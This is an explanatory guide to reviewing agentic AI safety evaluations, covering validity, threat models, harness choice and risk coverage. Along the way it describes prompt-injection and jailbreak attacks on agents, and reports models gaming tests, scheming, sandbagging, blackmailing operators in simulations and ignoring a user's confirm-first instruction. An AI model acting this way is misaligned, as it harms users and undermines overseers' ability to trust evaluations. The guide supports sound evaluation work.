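# How to review an agentic safety evaluation: a checklist for judging whether its results support its claims

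## What an agentic safety evaluation measures and what a reviewer decides

An agentic safety evaluation tests an *agent*, a language model that works over several steps through tools such as email, a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The testers give the agent tools and tasks in a controlled environment and count how often it does something harmful, or how often an attacker can make it do so. A *benchmark* is a published set of such tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026, only two of which date from 2023.

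Agentic safety evaluations have to score what an agent does as well as what it says. A filter can block a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't block a payment that an agent has already sent. An agent can also cause serious harm through a series of minor steps. The need to score actions creates much of the difficulty for a reviewer, meaning anyone who must decide how far to rely on the result.

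### One run, from task to rate

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI office assistant will obey instructions from strangers. A tester writes a *task*, which is to pay the caterer's invoice that arrived this morning. The *environment* is a mock mailbox and a mock bank, with tools for reading mail and sending money. The tester adds a line to the caterer's email that tells whoever reads it to send the money to a different account. That line is the pressure towards harm. Researchers call this form of pressure *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task.

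The model acts on the mailbox only through software called the *harness*, which supplies its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop. The harness carries out each tool call the model requests, returns the output and prompts the model for its next step. (Some writers also use "evaluation harness" for the separate system that launches runs and collects grades.) The agent lists the inbox, opens the email, reads the planted line along with the rest of the message, and calls the payment tool. The *transcript* is the full record of one run, with its messages, tool calls, tool outputs and final state.

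A *scorer* then classifies the run as safe or unsafe. In this example, the scorer can be a short program that searches the mock bank's records for a transfer to the attacker's account. When no simple rule captures the harm, testers use human graders or a second language model, called the *judge*. Testers repeat this process over many tasks, preferably running each task several times, because the same agent can behave differently each time. If the money reached the attacker in 60 of 600 attacked runs, the *attack success rate* is 10%.

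AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, works much like this, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in email, banking, travel and office settings. In AgentHarm, by contrast, the user openly requests a harmful task such as fraud. In ODCV-Bench there is no attacker, but the agent has a performance target that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety constraint. Other benchmarks test the agent's own tendencies, such as resistance to shutdown, or put several agents together to see whether they collude.

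Rates with similar names can measure different things. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using the benchmarks' official scorers. AgentHarm's main score averages the share of grading criteria that the agent met on each harmful job. An agent that meets half the criteria on every job scores the same as one that meets all the criteria on half the jobs and refuses the rest. For InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, they computed the rate over valid outputs only, and just 38.7% of one model's outputs were valid.

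### Why the rate is harder to trust than an exam score

A question-and-answer test has one prompt, one reply and one answer key. An agent's actions change its environment, so a mistake at the second step affects what it encounters at the third. An evaluation should check the resulting state directly instead of relying on the agent's report. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The evaluation should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Changes made in one run can also affect later runs. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the file history from earlier attempts.

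An agent can reach the same outcome in many ways, and test designers do not foresee all of them. In a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and "failed" the test as written, although its solution served the user better. In a safety test, a scorer that checks only for one forbidden tool call will miss an agent that leaks a file another way.

The setup also affects the score. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. An Anthropic researcher found ambiguous tasks and grading so rigid that it rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Because several things changed at once, the increase can't be attributed to the harness alone. The effect of budget is easier to isolate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy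 third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a tenfold larger budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget.

Both examples concern ability, where a poor setup makes an agent look weak, but in a safety test the same setup can make an agent look safe. For example, an agent that runs out of budget halfway through a fraud is recorded as not completing one.

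### Task validity and outcome validity

Two links have to hold before a score tracks anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, named them while drawing up their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Task validity* holds when an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the property under test. *Outcome validity* holds when the scorer reports a pass if and only if the agent did in fact pass. Written as a chain:

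agent has the property ⇔ agent passes the task ⇔ scorer reports a pass

The airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, lacked task validity. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to recognise this and decline. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned nothing, and it passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did.

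The recorded result can also be wrong even when the task is fair and the agent makes an honest attempt. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair faults in real software, and the scorer runs automated tests on each repair. Those tests miss some cases, so a wrong repair can be recorded as a success.

Safety benchmarks can easily have the same faults, though neither of these is one. The office assistant might appear to resist the planted line only because it never opened the email, which breaks the first link. Or it might pay the attacker without mentioning it, and a scorer that searches only its closing message for the attacker's account number would miss the payment, which breaks the second link. Each link can also fail in the opposite direction, when agents that behaved well get low scores because the task was impossible or the scorer was too strict.

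### Validity belongs to a claim

In the mainstream view of educational and psychological testing, checking both links is not enough to call a benchmark valid or invalid. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of the American professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On that definition, "the validity of the test" makes no sense unless someone adds what the scores are for. A mathematics test might place pupils in the right course but predict little about their success at college.

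Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is weak evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems barely test. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs, even when the score is the same. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists reject this view of validity, but a reviewer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the reviewer's decision always concerns some claim.

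In the reruns by Wang and colleagues, 18 models had results on three of the benchmarks. Among them, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm (0.89, where 1 is safest) but the second-worst on InjecAgent (0.32). The two benchmarks measure different behaviour, so a reviewer needs to ask which one bears on the decision at hand. For someone deciding whether to let the model read customers' email, InjecAgent is far more relevant than AgentHarm.

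*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that testing two systems with the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. In the InjecAgent figures, for example, one procedure produced a rate based on fewer than two-fifths of the outputs for one model and all of them for another. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) stresses that evidence for one use of results does not carry over to another. Results good enough to flag faulty test items may not support conclusions about a model's behaviour.

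The reviewer decides whether a particular result supports a particular claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes a workable procedure for this from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The reviewer states the inference someone wants to draw, gathers evidence for and against the conditions it requires, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

### Four possible verdicts

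Because an inference can be cut back, a review has more outcomes than pass and fail.

The result may *support the claim* as stated, but more often it will probably *support a narrower claim*. If the office assistant withstands 600 prewritten attacks, the company knows that it withstands those attacks in that harness, but knows much less about how it would handle a patient attacker who revises each attempt. OpenAI likewise says that a test without the strongest credible attack may support only a claim about resistance to simpler prompting. A narrow claim is often enough for a narrow deployment, so this verdict is not a rejection.

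A result is *inconclusive* when the evidence is too weak, or too little of it can be inspected, to decide either way. Wang and colleagues detected no link between models' safety scores and their success on ordinary customer-service tasks, after allowing for the models' general knowledge. But with about 20 models, they could reliably have detected only a strong correlation, of roughly 0.62 or more, so they do not conclude that the two are unrelated.

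A result is *invalid* for a claim when the number does not track the property at all, so that more runs of the same kind would not help. R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads stored transcripts and labels each one safe or unsafe, comes close to this if someone takes its headline score as a measure of telling the two apart. The headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe transcripts that the model catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the proportion π of unsafe transcripts, which gives

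F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π at 0.527, the score is 0.690. Five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. The result is invalid because of the scoring formula, not the transcripts, so the same labels might still support the claim if scored another way.

### Who reviews, and what they can see

A reviewer's verdict depends partly on what material they can access. A journal referee usually has the paper, sometimes with code and a sample of tasks. Procurement staff often have only a vendor's summary with one rate. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes benchmark documentation for giving limited evidence about individual test items. Without that evidence, an outsider can hardly check either link in the chain. Regulators' access depends on their legal powers, but they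 have a direct interest because the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

A developer's own safety team can normally read every transcript. Some outside evaluators can see nearly as much. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models, access to its models' reasoning traces (records of intermediate reasoning).

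METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reviewer with only the first figure could not have made that correction. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. A reviewer who cannot read any should ask for them and, if the claim depends on what they contain, give a verdict of "inconclusive" until they arrive.

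### The checks in order

| | Check | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim and threat model | What exactly do the authors claim, and against what harm, by which route, from whom? |
| 2 | Risk coverage | Do the tests exercise the risks in the claim, and in enough depth? |
| 3 | Origin and soundness of the tasks | Where did the tasks come from, and can an agent pass or fail them for the wrong reason? |
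| 4 | Meaning of a low failure rate | Did the agent behave safely, or was it unable, unwilling to do anything, or aware of the test? |
| 5 | Scoring and judge validation | Does the scorer's verdict match what happened in the run? |
| 6 | Adaptive attacks | Did the attackers revise their attacks in response to the defence, and with what budget? |
| 7 | Statistics | Are there enough tasks and repeated runs for the precision of the claim? |

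Doing the checks in order saves work because each one depends on those above it. A reviewer cannot judge coverage without a stated claim. If an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks, the pass rate measures the wrong quantity, and a careful confidence interval does not fix that. Paying experts for weeks of fresh attacks makes little sense if the scorer cannot detect a successful one.

The checks are also mostly ordered by effort. A reviewer can often settle the first two from the paper in an afternoon, while the middle ones need task files and transcripts, and adaptive attacks need skilled people. The exception is statistics, which is quick to check but comes last. A reviewer who notices that a claim of "less than 1%" rests on twenty runs may as well record that at once. When a check fails, the reviewer can also narrow the claim and continue down the table with the narrower version.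 The review stops early only if no useful claim survives.

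## The claim and the threat model

A report often states its claim at several strengths. The abstract may describe an agent as robust, the results may give an attack success rate on one benchmark, and the limitations section may state that the testers wrote every attack in advance. The reviewer should ask what result would disprove the version that someone will act on, which is usually the strongest.

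The claim "Our agent is robust to prompt injection" is too vague to be proved false. If an attack succeeds, its authors can reply that "robust" never meant immune, or that no real attacker would have tried that attack. To rule out those replies, the claim needs a *threat model*, a statement of what could cause harm, by which route, with what knowledge and resources, and against what.

### From a slogan to a claim that can fail

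CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, builds its prompt-injection tests from "hijacking scenarios" much like the caterer example. It counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task. This criterion defines which event to count, but not who the attacker is or what the agent has permission to do.

The table fills in eight fields for the office assistant that pays the caterer. The last column fills them in for AgentDojo at its default settings, based on the *AgentDojo* page of Inspect Evals, an open library of ready-to-run tests.

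| Field | Claim about the office assistant | Default AgentDojo run |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The company's money | Mock files, messages, bookings and bank accounts |
| Harmful event | A payment to an account the supplier never gave | Any goal on a fixed list, from a bank transfer to a friendly email |
| Entry channel | Incoming email and attachments | Data that the agent's tools return |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the product and its tools, but not its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Not varied: one stock message claims priority over earlier instructions |
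| Attacker's budget | 20 emails per task, revised after each failure | One prewritten attack per case |
| Tools and permissions | Reads all mail, pays up to £500 without asking | Mock email, calendar, files, Slack, travel and banking, with a terminal in some tasks |
| Safeguards switched on | The vendor's injection filter | None beyond the model's own training |
| User population | Accounts staff who handle supplier invoices | Scripted office, travel and banking requests |

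With invented numbers, the slogan becomes: "With the filter on and a £500 limit, an outsider who can only send email and may revise the attack 20 times diverts the payment in fewer than 2% of tasks where accounts staff ask the assistant to pay an invoice." If testers working under these conditions divert 30 payments in 600 tasks, or 5%, the claim is false. A default AgentDojo run would provide little evidence about this claim because it matches almost none of the rows in the table.

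### Why each field matters

The choice of *asset* can reverse a ranking. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had three models attack and defend against one another. Overall, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the asset was a secret held in the session, a replication found that attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. When the attacker instead forged authority, for example by inserting a false reviewer score into an author's reply, Gemini lost 26 of 60 battles and Opus lost none. The overall rate would mislead a buyer whose agent holds passwords.

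Testers can also pick a *harmful event* that is too easy to resist. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that drafts a workshop announcement from planning notes. An attacker could tell it to abandon the job and print "HACKED", or ask for the same announcement with the start time moved from 10 to 11. The second result still looks like the work the user wanted. On language tasks, conventional attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, succeeded within three attempts in 3.2% of cases, while attacks that aimed at a plausible but wrong answer succeeded in 36.7%.

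For the *entry channel*, the reviewer should ask where an attack enters and how long it may take. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a document the agent reads today can corrupt its long-term memory and alter an unrelated session weeks later. Chu searched the literature up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. *Bad Memory* (2026) has since tested attacks through memory over sequences of sessions. When planted text promoted a particular payment card, GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all ten trials and Claude Opus in none. Ten trials is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

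The *knowledge* and *budget* a test gives its attacker can skew the measured success rate in opposite directions. Gong and colleagues gave their attack generator the user's request, a correct answer and, for agents, descriptions of the tools. A stranger sending an email would rarely know all that. But they fixed the attacks before testing and allowed only three attempts, fewer than a patient attacker would make. Their rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on that stranger's success rate.

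The attacker's budget also determines which success rate the claim should report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the contest's 37 harmful behaviours. If an attacker can keep trying, the share of behaviours matters more than the share of attempts.

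*User population* is easy to overlook when the attacker is someone else, but what users ask for affects how hard an attack is to resist. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, one user asks for total spending in March, which gives the agent no reason to follow instructions in a document. Another asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to take the payment details from text that an attacker may have written. An average over both kinds of request would understate the problem for a company whose staff mostly make the second kind.

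Permissions and safeguards cause most trouble when the test and the product differ, a problem taken up below.

### Five sources of pressure

Attackers are only one reason an agent might do harm. Li and colleagues sort benchmarks by the source of the pressure toward harm, and each source requires a different kind of test.

When the threat is a user who asks for harm, the test needs harmful requests, tools that could carry them out, and scoring that separates refusals from failed attempts. The evaluation should also report whether the requests were plain or disguised. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when asked directly and 73% when testers added a stock jailbreak, which is wording meant to defeat the model's refusals.

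When the threat is hostile content in the environment, the user is assumed to be innocent. The test needs a legitimate task, an attack in material that the task leads the agent to read, and a check that the agent read that material.

When the threat comes from incentives in the task, no one attacks the agent, but it can do better on its assigned goal by breaking a rule. Testers must not ask for the violation, or they will be measuring obedience. ODCV-Bench therefore runs its scenarios in two forms, one that instructs the agent to achieve the outcome and one that only sets a performance target to apply pressure. Some models behaved worse with the target alone.

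One threat is that an agent's own tendencies might lead it to resist shutdown or deceive its overseers without anyone prompting it. The test has to give the agent a believable opportunity to do either and then vary the circumstances, because one bad act doesn't show what caused it.

If the claim covers threats from other agents, the test needs at least two agents that can influence each other, and a record of what passes between them. In AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, checks on final outputs alone missed 41.7% of violations.

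A model's good result under one pressure is weak evidence of how it will behave under others, as Llama 3.1 8B's opposite results on AgentHarm and InjecAgent suggested. Li and colleagues found a similar gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fully carried out only 6% of AgentHarm's harmful requests but broke constraints in 45% of runs on ODCV-Bench, which tests behavior under incentives.

Such gaps are also to be expected because noticing that an instruction didn't come from the user is a different skill from recognising fraud. For example, one of AgentDojo's injected goals is to send an email that reads "Hey, how is it going?" An agent trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse this one, since the only thing wrong with it is that it didn't come from the user.

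### Capability, comparison and safeguards

The threat model describes what could go wrong. The reviewer also needs to know what type of claim the authors are making about it, because that determines which harness they should have used. OpenAI distinguishes three types of claim.

A *capability* claim is about what a system can do when testers try hard to draw out its best performance (elicitation). Testing it requires the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably assemble. The report should describe that setup, state the tokens, money and time used, and explain why the setup is a fair proxy for the capability. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, it is only a lower bound on the capability. This matters most when a developer claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous.

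A *controlled comparison* is a claim that one system outperforms another under the same conditions. The testers should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness for all systems or a small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. They should report these choices and their known limitations.

A *safeguard* claim is a claim that protections hold against a particular kind of attack. To support it, testers need to use the strongest credible attack that the adversary in the threat model could mount. The report should state which safeguards were on, how the testers built the attack, what harness they used to deliver it and how much effort they spent.

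A safeguard claim may involve two harnesses to check, the attacker's and the product's. A user with direct access to the model can build a harness to strengthen an attack, so a realistic test must allow for that. If the attacker can only send an email, the harness belongs to the product, and the testers should use it as the product does.

### One standard harness or the strongest for each system

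Evaluators disagree about how to compare systems fairly. Those who favor a standard harness argue that it rules out unequal tuning as an explanation for differences in scores. If one model gets a week of expert tuning and another gets an afternoon, the difference in their scores is partly due to the tuning. METR's time-horizon work takes this approach, using a shared task suite, one scoring method and a small set of reusable harnesses. When METR moved to new evaluation software and expanded the suite, it re-tested models under the new setup to keep its estimates comparable.

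The case against testing every model with the same software is that it does not give them an equal chance. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness uses *compaction*, a way of preserving the relevant context as a run gets longer. A harness without it would put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage that its users can avoid. OpenAI concedes that building the best harness for every task and system is currently impractical, so it proposes that capability evaluators at least run a baseline of its models in Codex, its coding agent. That is reasonable if customers use Codex, though OpenAI has an interest in tests that show its models at their most capable.

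The choice of harness seems to affect some safety scores more than others. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) ran each model in two harnesses. Injection attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5% of cases in one harness and 12.5% in the other, and against GPT-5.4 in 58.1% and 59.1%. Claude looks safer whichever harness is used for each model. On AgentDojo, by contrast, the attack success rate against GPT-4o is 47.7% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in the Inspect Evals version, which handles the agent and its tool calls differently. Both versions use the same attack, but differences in the tasks may account for part of the gap.

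A reviewer can usually judge the choice of harness by the decision the results will inform. Someone choosing between two models before building a harness should want a comparison in a standard harness, preferably repeated in a second one to see whether the ranking holds. A government asking whether a model could help a skilled attacker should want the strongest harness available. A company about to deploy a product needs results from that product's harness, which may be neither standard nor the strongest available.

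### Claims about what an agent tends to do

OpenAI's three types leave out *propensity*, which is what a model will try to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI says in a footnote that it does not try to resolve how outside evaluators should test claims about propensity or misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). A harness that supports longer runs might change which unintended behaviours appear.

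The most useful guidance comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A personal post by a member of its staff, *methodology for inferring propensities of llms*, separates three claims:

- Current safety training reliably prevents flagrant misbehaviour.
- It does not, and models sometimes misbehave badly for whatever reason.
- It does not, and the reason is the one that theorists of misalignment predict, such as a model calculating that shutdown would obstruct its goals.

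One clear case, such as a model blackmailing its operator in a simulated company, is strong evidence against the first claim. It is almost no help in telling the second from the third, because the model might have been playing a role. According to the post, researchers need an explicit model of how the AI makes decisions to support the third claim, and should judge that model by how well it predicts behaviour in environments they held back. José Hernández-Orallo, an evaluation researcher, similarly complained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that finding one prompt that works is not enough. He said safety researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, under what conditions it occurs, and by what mechanism.

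*Propensity Inference* (2026), also from AISI, gives an idea of the work involved. The researchers registered their plan in advance, varied 12 features of the situation independently across 11 environments, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Strategic features (roughly, those that would matter to an agent weighing consequences) predicted misbehaviour about as well as non-strategic ones. The post's author, who worked on the study, still thinks it falls short of the standard he sets.

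A finding of *no* misbehaviour needs just as much care. In AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, testers placed three Claude models in a simulated AI company as research assistants, looked for sabotage of safety work and found none. They built the simulation to resemble real use and checked whether the models could tell the two apart, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. AISI also warns that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. The result supports the claim that testers saw no sabotage in these scenarios, but it is not enough to show that these models do not sabotage safety work in general.

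When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, it gave the model a motive by suggesting that high scores might block its deployment, and compared those runs with counterfactual ones. It also read the model's reasoning traces and found signs that complicated an otherwise reassuring result. For a propensity claim, a reviewer should ask for varied scenarios, a comparison condition and access to the reasoning, and should expect to narrow the claim if any is missing.

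### When the claim and the test do not match

With both the claim and the test written out in the same fields, mismatches are usually easy to see. Three are common.

**Some evaluations make claims about a product after testing only the bare model.** A product adds filters, memory, retrieval and sometimes more agents, so testing the model alone can overstate or understate the product's risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a research assistant through a poisoned document. The attack succeeds only if a search finds the document, a ranking step keeps it, and the model that writes the summary follows the injected text. Testers can save effort by inserting the text just before that last model. This shows whether the model follows the text once it arrives, but not whether an outsider could get it there,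 so the result may overstate the product's risk. Extra components can also increase the risk. In one comparison that Li and colleagues cite, attack success rose from 62.5% for a single agent to 83.7% for a team under central control.

**Tests that use only novice attacks cannot support a claim about expert attackers.** AISI's specialists found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically and maintained it across turns. A test in which volunteers type in well-known jailbreaks does not show whether safeguards would withstand attackers with those skills. Inspect Evals acknowledges the same limit in its version of AgentDojo, which does not include the better, unpublished attacks that the US and UK institutes have developed.

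**A test with few tools does not support a claim about an agent with full permissions.** In a study of scheming (an agent covertly pursuing its own ends), Li and colleagues found that removing one tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%. If they had started with the smaller toolset, they might have concluded that the agent hardly schemed. Similarly, a vendor's test of an assistant that could only read email should not reassure a customer who plans to let the assistant send money.

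If a claim doesn't match what was tested, the reviewer narrows it by rewriting it to name the tested configuration, such as "the model alone, against prewritten attacks, with read-only tools". If the report doesn't say which tools or safeguards were on, the reviewer should ask for the configuration file, or for the system prompt and tool list.

### Questions for the reviewer

- Which sentence will someone act on, and what result would show it to be false?
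- Can you fill in all eight fields of the threat model, for the claim and again for the test?
- Is the success rate per attempt, or the share of tasks or harms for which any attempt succeeded?
- Which of the five sources of pressure did the test apply, and does the claim stray into another?
- Is the claim about capability, comparison, safeguards or propensity, and does the harness suit it?
- Were the model version, tools, permissions and safeguards the same as in the system that people will use?
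- Where a field differs, does the difference make the agent look safer or less safe?

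## Which risks the tests cover, and how deeply

Once the claim names a harm and a route, the reviewer can check whether the tests cover both. Many reports list risk categories without giving the number of tests in each. An agent can then be called "safe across ten risk categories" even when nearly all the tests concern two of them.

### Building a coverage matrix

A *coverage matrix* is a table showing how many distinct tests cover each risk under different conditions. Each row is a risk category, and each column pairs a source of pressure (a user's request, hostile content, the task itself, the agent's own tendencies or other agents) with a type of environment, from mock tools to live websites.

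The number of distinct tests is often far smaller than the headline figure. According to Li and colleagues, AgentHarm expands 110 base tasks into 440, and RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, expands 80 into 3,802. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases are the product of 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, so the number of different attacks is probably closer to 62. Variants help show whether wording or context changes the agent's behaviour, but paraphrasing a request to forge an invoice doesn't test a new risk. A workable rule is to count two cases as one test if they have the same harm, route, tools and correct response.

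Some tests fit two rows. A test in which a planted email makes the office assistant send out a client list concerns both prompt injection and privacy. Li and colleagues sort tool-related harms by root cause, which would put this test under prompt injection. A reviewer may prefer another rule but has to apply it throughout, or some tests will be counted twice.

Suppose a vendor reports that its office assistant was "94% safe in 2,000 tests across ten risk categories". The task file contains five wordings of each test, so there are only 400 distinct tests. Assume the agent behaves the same way on all five wordings.

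| Risk category | User request, mock tools | Hostile content, mock tools | Task itself, mock tools | Own tendencies, mock tools | Other agents, mock tools | Any pressure, real software | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 140 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 220 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 220 |
| Tool misuse | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 of 12 |
| Goal misalignment | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
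| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Memory | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Environment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Autonomy and control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Privacy | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Two cells hold 90% of the tests (360 of 400). The agent failed about 1% of those and half of the other 40, so the overall failure rate of 6% mostly describes misuse and injection. Giving every category equal weight would raise the rate to about 35%, but that figure is no better, because one robustness test would count as much as 220 injection tests.

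The reviewer can accept the claim for misuse and injection with mock tools, but should strike out "across ten risk categories". The categories with few tests still provide useful evidence, since six failures in ten privacy tests are a reason to investigate. However, passing a single robustness test is not enough to show that the agent is robust.

An empty cell is a fault only if the claim depends on the missing test. If an assistant works alone and keeps no memory between sessions, its vendor can leave most of the multi-agent and memory rows blank.

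### What 40 benchmarks cover

The ten rows come from Li and colleagues' catalogue. *Tool misuse* here means carrying out a harmless goal badly, for example by emailing the wrong person. *Goal misalignment* means meeting the letter of a request while breaking a rule or defeating the request's purpose. *Environment* covers damage to the agent's surroundings, from household accidents to compromised software supply chains. *Robustness* covers actions based on invented facts, errors that spread through a plan, and inconsistent behaviour in equivalent situations.

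Nine of the 40 benchmarks have multi-agent risks as a main target, and seven have memory. Autonomy and privacy have six each, injection and tool misuse five each, misuse and goal misalignment four each, and environment three. No benchmark is mainly about robustness, though seven touch on it. (Some benchmarks have more than one main target.)

Li and colleagues also coded how each benchmark tests, along six axes:

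| Axis | Number of benchmarks, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Hostile content 13, other agents 9, task or incentives 8, agent's own tendencies 6, user's request 4 |
| Environment | Sandbox 34, containers with real tools 4, live systems 1, tools imitated by a language model 1 |
| What the agent may use | Fixed set of tools 26, open-ended tools such as code execution 7, planning with memory 6, text only 1 |
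| Scoring | Fixed rules 28, model judge 7, mixture 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
| What counts as a failure | One action 16, a pattern across scenarios 11, the outcome of a run 10, an underlying tendency 3 |
| Usefulness | Safety only 24, reported separately 12, combined with safety 3, over-refusal tested 1 |

The second table shows that a high number of benchmarks can hide a lack of variety. Six of the seven memory benchmarks deal only with memory, and all six use hostile content in a sandbox and score single actions. None of the six tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software condenses a long conversation to save space. Li and colleagues cite a user who reported telling OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to confirm before acting and then watching it delete their inbox. The three environment benchmarks all concern household robots in simulation, so citing all three would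 give a report no evidence about damage to a company's servers.

Li and colleagues argue that relying on sandboxes makes agents look safer than they are. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, reports unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks, depending on the agent. ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools, reports failures in 23.9% of cases for the safest agent tested. This comparison is weak evidence because the ToolEmu figure covers only the safest agent and the two benchmarks use different tasks. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require running the same agents on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

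### How far to trust the catalogue

The first author read each paper and marked its risk coverage against a fixed rubric. Three language models then checked the cells for errors, and the team rechecked the four that at least two models suggested correcting. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the 450 cells, which cover the main 40 papers and five related works. Li and colleagues warn that this is not agreement between independent coders, since the models saw the existing marks and may have been influenced by them.

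Some of the catalogue's classifications are open to dispute. It lists AgentDojo among the benchmarks that run in containers, while *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, a competing test platform, describes AgentDojo's tools as static and synthetic. Reclassifying one benchmark would barely change the totals, but a reviewer relying on a single entry should check it against the benchmark itself.

The counts also show which risks benchmarks are designed to test, not how many tests they include for each. The search ended in March 2026, so "none" means none found by then. The catalogue is a good guide to what a new report is likely to have missed, but it can't replace a matrix of that report's own tests.

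### Weighting failures by severity

Even a well-filled matrix doesn't separate minor failures from severe ones within a cell. Only two of the 40 benchmarks, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, weight harm by severity. The others may count an unnecessary notification the same as a $10,000 payment to the wrong account.

Suppose that in 100 tests agent A sends eight unnecessary notifications and agent B makes two unnecessary payments. B has the lower failure rate, 2% against 8%. But if a notification has a weight of 1 and a payment has a weight of *w*, the totals are 8 for A and 2*w* for B, so B is worse whenever *w* is more than 4. Most companies should prefer A, even if they haven't settled on an exact weight.

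How much weight to give each level of severity is a matter of judgement, and a single weighted score can hide that choice. A reviewer should therefore ask for the definition of each level and the number of failures at that level. The reviewer should also check how severe a failure must be to count towards the headline rate. ODCV-Bench, for example, includes runs graded 1 or 2 for severity in its severity summary but does not count them towards its misalignment rate.

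### Choosing a list of risks

It is better for a reviewer to start from an outside list of risks, chosen to suit the claim, because a list taken from the report under review won't show which risks the report left out.

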